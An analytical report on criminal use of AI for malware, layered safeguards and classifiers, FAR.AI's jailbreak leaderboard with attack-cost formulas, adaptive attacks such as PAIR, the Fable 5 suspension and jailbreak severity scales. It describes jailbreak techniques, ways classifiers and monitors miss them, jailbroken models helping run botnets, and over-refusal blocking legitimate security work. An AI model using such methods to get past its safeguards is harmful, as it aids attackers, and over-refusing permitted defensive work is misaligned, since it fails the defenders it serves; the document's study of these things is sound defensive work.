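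Other attackers stay with the same model but use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and several of its cases involve stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The stolen keys gave these attackers free computing power and made their activity appear to come from the keys' owners.

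Stolen keys do not give attackers every model they want. Another group in the same report tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and none worked. The effort suggests that at least some criminals think the best models are much better than the ones they can already use.

### Working code is only part of an attack

Someone who has working ransomware still has to find victims, infect them, run the servers that control the program, negotiate with victims and collect payments that investigators can't trace. In 2023, Pa Pa and colleagues pointed to these tasks as a barrier that remained even if a chatbot wrote the code.

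Two cases from the Cisco Talos study show how much this other work can matter. A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on a software flaw called React2Shell into a system for stealing passwords, access keys and source code. The investigators considered the attacker a novice to intermediate programmer who was more experienced at running intrusions. The code mislabelled vulnerabilities and had features that didn't work as advertised, but it still collected data from 54 systems out of a list of 9,180. That is about 0.6%, which can be worthwhile when the search is automated. The user with the Android televisions also had a working tool, but could not maintain it without the model's help.

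Cisco Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) similarly reports that beginners struggled to get beyond creating the tools they needed. More experienced users failed too. One junior to intermediate security tester had an AI system build a password-guessing program, which tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. In another project, an AI agent repeatedly tried to take over a live server and eventually recorded that the attack had failed.

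This barrier is weaker now that AI agents can do some of the other work. Researchers at Trend Micro examined more than 200 session records from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini to run a botnet. He moved the botnet to a new control system in six minutes and did only 11% of the work himself, according to Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*. He wrote what he wanted in plain Russian, and the AI designed, installed and debugged the system. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* says he was using a jailbroken version of Gemini, which also helped him guess victims' passwords and write propaganda.

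The cases Anthropic published in 2026 go further. The French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, AI agents changed and rebuilt the program until it escaped detection. In the 2023 tests by Pa Pa and colleagues, the models' attempts to disguise malware had usually made it more likely to be detected. The contrast shows how much the technical limits have changed, but not what a beginner could do, because GTG-20006 was a skilled group with its own tools.

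Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which seems to contradict the findings from the recovered conversations. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, while the Cisco Talos study included people who achieved very little. Several of the attackers Anthropic described also had relevant experience. One group included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company.

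The evidence fits the conclusion that AI lets a capable person do work that once needed a team, but AI has not been shown to give a complete beginner the same abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise describes productivity gains in malware development and other stages of an attack. Faster work is still a serious problem for defenders, since one person can attack many more targets, and most of the attacks in Anthropic's report used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and known software flaws.

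### What refusals cost attackers

Refusals caused attackers trouble in several of these cases. The Spanish-speaking attacker lost time arguing with a model before replacing it, and the user with the Android televisions had to keep persuading the model to continue. When the security tester who tried to guess passwords asked an AI system to run a dangerous exploit against a company's live website, it refused and asked for written authorisation. It also refused to build a form for stealing login details, but it helped with other attacks after a short claim of ownership.

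Cisco Talos nevertheless concludes that safeguards gave little protection, since most users got what they wanted. This reasonably describes the people its researchers observed, but it can't show how many others gave up. If 1,000 people asked a chatbot for malware and 900 stopped after the first refusal, an investigator who found only the other 100 could see a workaround in every case. Nobody knows the real proportion of people who give up. Counting new malware would not reveal it either, because a finished program usually doesn't show how much AI contributed, as Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy* points out.

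How much a refusal hinders someone also depends on their skill. An experienced programmer can divide the task, recognise a missing part, run another model or write the refused part by hand, while a beginner may not know how to do these things. Refusals therefore probably work best against people who would have struggled to carry out an attack anyway. They may still prevent real harm if there are many such people, or if models become able to do everything that a beginner cannot.

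Attackers who use a company's model also risk detection. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all found malicious users through activity on their own services, and banned accounts or took other action. Refusals can help with detection, because someone who rephrases a refused request many times leaves a suspicious record. But developers can also detect attackers whom the model has never refused.

Detection often came too late to prevent harm. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic stopped it, and attackers with stolen keys could go unnoticed for weeks because their requests appeared to come from legitimate customers. A refusal can make detection harder if it leads an attacker to switch to a model on a private computer, where no provider sees the requests. Refusing then helps overall only if using a weaker model hinders the attacker more than the loss of information hinders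 the defenders.

Refusals cause little of the faulty code often cited as another drawback of making malware with chatbots. The scripts in the Trend Micro tests failed because GPT-3.5 made mistakes, and a fully compliant model of the same ability would have made them too. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude's output included passwords that didn't work and public information described as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the same improvements in reliability that help honest programmers will reduce them.

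Refusals can indirectly make code worse by pushing an attacker towards a less capable model or leaving them with parts that were not designed to work together. Both effects depend on the attacker's alternatives being worse than what they wanted. That difference in quality seems to have mattered to Trim and to the group that tried to reach an unreleased model. It will matter less for any particular kind of malware once freely available models can write it reliably.

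Anthropic reports that none of the attackers in its 2026 cyber cases used its Fable or Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against harmful cyber work. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the attackers may have found the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models good enough. Misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would not appear in its report.

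## Safeguards beyond the model's own refusal

Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models both have safeguards that act before, during and after an answer. These matter most when a jailbreak has worked on the model, because they can still stop the answer or help the company identify the user.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for a keylogger. The provider first checks the account, since vetted customers may get a version with fewer restrictions. An input classifier then scans the request and can block it before the model writes anything. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it. If the model complies, other systems can monitor the answer and stop it partway. Later, the provider can review the user's other activity and close the account.

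*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes most of these steps for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier scans every conversation for information related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In the two larger models, Sol and Terra, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it answers. If this classifier detects a possible problem, it pauses the answer and sends it to a separate reasoning model, which allows or withholds the answer. A user's behaviour can also trigger an automated review of their other conversations. In some cases a manual review follows, and OpenAI may suspend or ban the user.

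Several layers are much stronger than one only if they fail on different requests. If three layers each missed 10% of harmful requests independently, $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ would pass all three. But if all three missed the same requests, 10% would still get through. An extra layer therefore helps most when it uses different evidence from the others.

### Which layer suits which prompt

Filters for unnatural text can catch adversarial suffixes but not role-play, which reads like ordinary prose. Checking the model's answer works better for role-play, because an output classifier can recognise a keylogger whether the user asked for it directly or through a character in a novel.

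Output classifiers help against reverse-psychology jailbreaks in the same way if the answer contains something an attacker could use. They need not block a protective answer, such as a list of ransomware's warning signs.

Text filters can also miss harmful content. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) recommend filters that can read common encodings and text inside images, and consider the whole conversation. They also recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, which may show that it is complying even when the visible answer is encoded. Classifiers that use the model's internal activity instead of its text are another option, although the one Zhao and colleagues built missed many persuasion prompts.

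No check on content can expose a good pretext, because a real penetration tester and an impostor may send the same words and need the same code. The provider has to verify the person or organisation instead. Requests split into harmless-looking parts are hard to catch because each part may deserve an answer. Reviewing many conversations from one account is more likely to reveal what the parts are for, although by then the user may already have the answers.

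### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing or spreading malware, destroying data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, moving from one compromised machine to others | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
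| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, analysing logs, responding to incidents, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Anthropic aims to block both malware development and penetration testing regardless of who asks, so falsely claiming to be an authorised tester doesn't help a user if the classifier recognises the task. The drawback is that real testers can be blocked too, even when they describe their jobs truthfully.

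Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities depend on what other AI models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models could find, since this helps defenders. It aims to stop the model from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, and from generating exploits automatically. A task could therefore move from the high-risk to the low-risk category as other models improve, even if Fable 5 does not change.

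The cyber classifiers do not cover some kinds of online crime, such as cryptocurrency wallet theft and scams that involve no malware, although separate classifiers block some of these activities.

Anthropic also built in a "safety margin", which means the classifiers block some harmless requests because they look too similar to harmful ones. In an invented example, a classifier gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1, and a service receives 100 harmful and 9,900 legitimate security requests. With a limit of 0.8, the classifier might block 90 of the harmful requests and 100 of the legitimate ones. Lowering the limit to 0.4 might raise these numbers to 99 and 1,000, stopping nine more harmful requests but blocking 900 more legitimate ones. Anthropic gives no real figures in its description of Fable 5's classifiers, but it says the margin is larger than for its previous models.

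### Published tests of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reports Anthropic's figures for an earlier system that uses classifiers to screen prompts and answers. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% against the protected version. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

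A newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first screens all traffic with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious conversations to an expensive one. Suppose the cheap check adds 1% to the cost of an answer, the expensive check adds 50%, and 2% of conversations need both. The average additional cost is then

$$1\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 2\%$$

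Cunningham and colleagues report that their system uses one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every prompt together with its answer, and that it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Both papers concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, and few ordinary users ask about anything close to the forbidden subjects. In security work, legitimate and harmful requests overlap much more. A low block rate across all traffic can also hide a high rate for one group. If a cyber classifier blocked 0.05% of all requests, and every blocked request came from security work that made up 1% of the traffic, it would block 5% of that work.

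### Verified access

OpenAI tries to reduce this problem with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that requires security professionals to pass identity checks before they can use the company's strongest security capabilities. OpenAI announced the programme on 5 February 2026, together with $10 million in grants for using its models, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* reports that the company later expanded the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for defensive tasks such as taking apart compiled programs.

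OpenAI plans to reserve GPT-5.6's riskiest capabilities for vetted organisations, which will receive versions with fewer safeguards. It restricted the first preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June 2026, even further. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports that OpenAI limited the preview, at the US government's request, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this limit as a short-term step.

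Verification changes the odds that make pretexts hard to handle. In the earlier example, 90 real testers and 10 impostors send the same prompt. If 80% of the testers and 10% of the impostors pass the check, the permissive model serves 72 testers and one impostor. The other 18 testers are still shut out, perhaps because they work alone or can't provide the right documents.

An identity check can establish who someone is and where they work, but a verified tester may still attack a company that never hired them. Criminals can also use someone else's verification through stolen accounts and keys, which several attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used. Accounts with fewer safeguards are more valuable to steal. Providers therefore still need to monitor the customers they trust most.

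### FAR.AI's test of four leading models

Companies usually test their safeguards with their own methods, which makes the results hard to compare. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also tests unreleased models for developers, published a common test. For it, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public papers, code repositories and online communities. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others add elements such as a persona or a claim of authority, change the form of the text, or send a follow-up message.

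The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. The team chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The targets were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The requests, 72 in each of five domains, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Malware was one of six subjects in the more technical half of the cyber requests.

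Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The team then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. An answer counted as a success only if an AI judge found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

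| Model | Plain cyber requests answered | Plain cyber requests blocked before the model wrote anything | Universal jailbreaks in any domain: random / expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 72 | 100% | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 72 | 87.5% | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 72 | 0% | 18 / 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3 of 72 | 0% | 63 / 385 |

The models performed about the same on the plain requests, even though the team sent each request ten times and counted a single useful answer as a safeguard failure. On a test of refusals alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked as safe as Fable 5. With jailbreaks, the models differed greatly. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% were universal in at least one domain for Grok and 46% for Gemini.

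Neither Gemini nor Grok blocked any of the plain cyber requests before the model started to answer, so only later safeguards could stop them. Both blocked most biological requests at this early stage, at average rates of 99% for Gemini and 82% for Grok. Biology was also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Since the underlying model is the same in every domain, this is fairly good evidence that a separate classifier helps prevent jailbreaks.

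This isn't proof, because the companies may also have trained their models more thoroughly to refuse biological requests. Defences other than blocking requests at the start can also work. OpenAI's system blocked less than 2% of plain chemical requests before GPT-5.6 Sol began to answer, but the team found no universal jailbreak for Sol in chemistry either. Sol's own refusals, or the classifier that monitors it during an answer, must have stopped those attacks.

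### What the dollar figures mean

In FAR.AI's best-known results, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol. The team appears to have calculated the two lower figures by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which would imply total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

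An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of those 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated the expected cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably. In slightly simplified notation, this is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[8 + s\,(103-8)\big] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and continues to 103 only if it succeeds on at least half of them. A share $s$ of combinations passes this first step. $V/W$ is the number of combinations tested divided by the number expected to pass both steps, and $R$ increases the cost when the successful combinations are near-duplicates.

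Suppose an attempt costs $0.20, 10% of combinations pass the first step, one in 50 passes both, and there are no duplicates. The expected cost is

$$0.20 \times (8 + 0.1 \times 95) \times 50 = \$175$$

An attacker who skipped the first step and tried every combination on 103 requests would spend $1,030. With the first step, the estimates for cyber requests were $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in the same domain, probably because it uses the simple average.

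For Fable 5 and Sol, $W$ was practically zero, so the formula gives no finite answer, and the researchers used a statistical limit instead. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random combinations would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, or one in 334. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that universal jailbreaks are no more common than that among the combinations they sampled from. They converted this limit into $14,200.

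The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100. The report also gives the same figure whether or not the attacker uses the cheap first step, even though that step cut the estimate for Gemini in the cyber domain from about $6,200 to $581. The limit may therefore be much too high for a careful attacker. The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar estimates because it stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions.

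Other choices in the test affect how well the prices apply to malware. A combination that succeeded on 70% of cyber requests would not count as universal, but it could easily be enough for someone who wants one keylogger. But the team did not check whether the answers were correct or gave attackers anything new, so some successes may have been useless. In a sample labelled by people, the AI judge missed 11.4% of the successful cyber jailbreaks and raised no false alarms, so the number of successes is probably somewhat too low. The prices also apply only to attackers who already have FAR.AI's software.

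The most important limitation is that all the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target's answers, as well as new searches for adversarial suffixes, because these would have cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), published soon afterwards, mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI and co-wrote its test, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a result that makes the test look less complete. But the article doesn't give the jailbreak's method, success rate or cost. The two results are compatible because a model can resist 1,500 fixed combinations and still fail against a different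 attack. Together they suggest that Sol is much harder to jailbreak than Grok or Gemini, but not impossible.

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but many make it hard to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for such problems and received only an automated reply. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 from anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement.

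### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested fixed and adaptive jailbreaks on the same models. The fixed prompts follow methods Wei and colleagues studied in 2023, including role-play and conflicting instructions. In the adaptive attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak in ordinary language. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted. The commercial models are the smaller versions their companies offered in late 2025, and the last two rows are open-weight models.

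| Model | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8% | 75% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.7% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.3% | 47% |

All six models resisted about 95% or more of the fixed prompts, so that test alone would make them look almost equally safe. Under the adaptive attack, their scores ranged from 20% to 99%. The attacker model writes prompts that the target's developer hasn't seen, unlike those that have circulated since 2023. The results show that a high score against known prompts is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, but they don't show how Fable 5 or Sol would respond to PAIR.

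The researchers left the providers' filters on, so the results for commercial models may combine refusals with other safeguards. They ran the open-weight models on their own computers, so Qwen's 99% probably comes from training alone. This suggests that a model's own refusal can be very robust against this attack. However, Qwen also turned down many harmless requests.

### When safeguards stop the wrong people

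Deniz and colleagues tested 121 models and found that those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to accept fewer harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39. They call this trade-off a "safety tax". On a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, Qwen 3.5 27B answered only 43%, while Gemini 3 Flash, which was much easier to jailbreak, answered 91%.

A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and accepting harmless requests is not fixed. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, resistance to jailbreaks rose from 71% to 98%, and average acceptance of harmless requests from 67% to 82%. Better training can evidently improve both. The harmless prompts came from general collections on subjects such as violence and deception, so they show little about how these models treat security professionals.

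Much of the over-refusal those professionals encounter is deliberate. Fable 5's rules are meant to block penetration tests and bug bounty work, even though companies ask for both. Some defensive work in the benign category is also close to what the rules prohibit. An analyst can ask how captured ransomware works, but the sample might not run in the lab until someone repairs it, and debugging malware is prohibited.

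OpenAI's stated aim is more permissive. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* lists vulnerability research and defensive testing among the legitimate work that the company's safeguards should allow. This difference showed in *MobileCybench*, where safeguards often interrupted Claude Opus 5's searches for vulnerabilities but never interrupted GPT-5.6 Sol's.

When a safeguard blocks a defender during a break-in, even the short delay of rephrasing a question can give the intruder time to reach more machines. A criminal who meets the same block can switch models, while a company's security staff may have permission to use only one or two approved products. FAR.AI's results show how much easier some alternatives are to jailbreak. A strict safeguard on one model therefore protects the public less than its test results suggest, unless that model can do something the others can't.

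Attackers can even use over-refusal to hide malware. Reports from August 2026 describe malware whose makers had added forbidden text so that AI analysis tools would refuse to read the file. The text does nothing when the program runs and is there only to make the analyst's request look dangerous to a safeguard. A classifier that reacts to a file's content may block it regardless of what the analyst wants to know. Security teams can limit the damage by treating a refusal as a warning sign and passing the file to a human analyst or to a tool that doesn't use a language model. If their software instead skips every file the AI refuses, the safeguard helps the malware avoid detection.

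## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to a leading AI model being taken offline for almost three weeks, while the people involved disagreed about whether the jailbreak mattered. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

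### The Fable 5 suspension

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the finding on 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

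Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request, described their experiment in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. They then asked it to fix the code and turned its output into scripts that test the fixes, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. These accounts may describe the same output, since a script that tests a fix usually has to try to trigger the original flaw.

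Anthropic defended itself by comparing Fable 5 with other models. It found that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Moussouris, who said Anthropic was not paying her, told The Atlantic that Fable 5's behaviour was "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order. Most of them had presumably not read the Amazon report, because Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had.

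David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the government's side. The Next Web (2026) quotes him as saying that "a highly credible trusted partner" had come forward with a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources saying the jailbreak report showed access to parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous cyber capabilities would soon follow.

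The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic assessed what the researchers had obtained, while officials seem to have worried about what someone else might obtain next. The experiment used known and planted flaws, so it shows that Fable 5 found flaws that weaker models also find, but not whether the same request would have led it to a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and only allowed probably harmless requests within its classifiers' safety margin. The published evidence favors Anthropic's view of what the researchers obtained, but it is less clear what else the technique could obtain.

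The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could find the same flaws. The classifier may therefore have blocked a technique that someone could have developed further, but it probably did little to hinder an attacker who wanted only what the Amazon researchers got.

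### Anthropic's severity scale

There was no agreed way to rate how serious the finding was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic first distinguished three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one unblocks requests in the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft that develops these distinctions into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

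The most important of its four axes is capability gain, or how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output, or significant help to experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model reports 20 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify the real ones.

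The second axis, breadth, measures how many different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization reflects how much effort and skill with language models an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes specialists months to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0.

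Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the risk, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities:

$$\log(G \times B \times W \times D) = \log G + \log B + \log W + \log D$$

Here $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ stand for the risk factors behind the four scores. This reading is an interpretation, though Anthropic does call the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Under a special rule, a score of 0 for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

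Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging library that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak got a model to find this flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would be high, because the attacker would learn of a way into a vast number of undefended systems. If the same kind of jailbreak got a present-day model to find it, the gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because the attacker could already find the flaw with any scanner.

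The example also shows why the total sets only a minimum level. A technique that found Log4Shell and nothing else would score 0 for breadth, so the total could understate the danger. Assessors may therefore raise the level for a single severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. They may also raise it if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak can be combined with others, but they may not lower it.

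In the Fable 5 dispute, the jailbreak's rating depends almost entirely on the scale's first axis. The technique was simple, and programmers make similar requests every day, so it would score high on ease and discoverability. It would still be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new, but would rank much higher if it could have exposed flaws that no other model finds.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

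In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. As Kumari explains, it is meant to provide a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3, which correspond closely to Anthropic's axes:

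| Anthropic's axis | Forum's score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks comparable to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Experts must steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
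| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Large spending, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. In Anthropic's July draft, a capability gain score of 0 ended the assessment, but any other score simply counted as one of four. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 on capability gain may still be harmful, and says developers should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings.

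The top score for capability gain has changed too. Anthropic's draft refers to what experts can do, whereas the Forum's version refers to what the same model could do without safeguards. This makes little difference for a model ahead of all its rivals. But a jailbreak of an average model could remove every safeguard and still give the attacker nothing that other tools don't, which seems to fit the descriptions of both 0 and 3. Presumably the comparison with other tools takes priority, but assessors would need a clear rule. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

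### Rating a role-play prompt that yields ordinary malware

Suppose somebody posts a role-play prompt online that gets a chatbot to write a working keylogger of a familiar kind. Anyone can find the prompt, and it works on the first try. But keyloggers are easy to obtain, and other models will write one, so the capability gain is 0. The jailbreak is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. Under the Forum's framework, the low capability gain limits the rating, however easy the prompt is to find and use.

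In Anthropic's draft, two reasonable assessors could reach very different levels if one gave the keylogger a 0 and the other a 1. The second might choose 1 because the keylogger was ready to run and saved a beginner some work. The other three scores would then count, and a famous prompt that works on many requests could score near the top on all of them. The Forum's ceiling should reduce this problem. The Forum's top score for scope is also harder to reach, since a prompt that produced several types of malware but nothing else would probably not count as covering two unrelated kinds of attack.

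Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse all malware development, so a jailbreak can break one of the company's strictest rules and still be rated informational. The rule determines what the model should decline, and the rating helps a developer decide what to repair first. A headline about a chatbot that "wrote malware" shows that a rule failed, but readers can't judge how serious the failure was unless the headline also explains what the attacker gained.

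Without capability gain, the same prompt can come out as very serious. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks by how many companies' models they work on, how many subjects they cover and how faithful the answers are. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* works through a jailbreak that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%:

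$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) \approx 6.95$$

A role-play prompt that worked perfectly on everything would score 10, even if it produced only textbook material. This score helps find weaknesses that transfer between models, but it does not measure harm.

### Problems with the scales

If the baseline includes other AI models, every developer can conclude that the jailbreak of its own model isn't serious. Suppose four chatbots can each write the same password stealer once a user has jailbroken them. Each developer can give the jailbreak of its own model a capability gain of 0, because the attacker could use one of the other three. Attackers would lose something if all four models were fixed, but none of the four scores would give a developer a reason to fix its own. The baseline depends on the model that is easiest to jailbreak, and *Introducing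 the AI Security Leaderboard* showed that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others.

Counting only what other models do without a jailbreak would solve part of this problem. Anthropic relied on this stricter test when it defended Fable 5, saying that other public models could find the reported flaws without a bypass.

Discoverability can change just as quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an automated method for refining attacks on closed models that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If a jailbreak gets a low discoverability score because finding it took months of specialist work, that score may soon be out of date.

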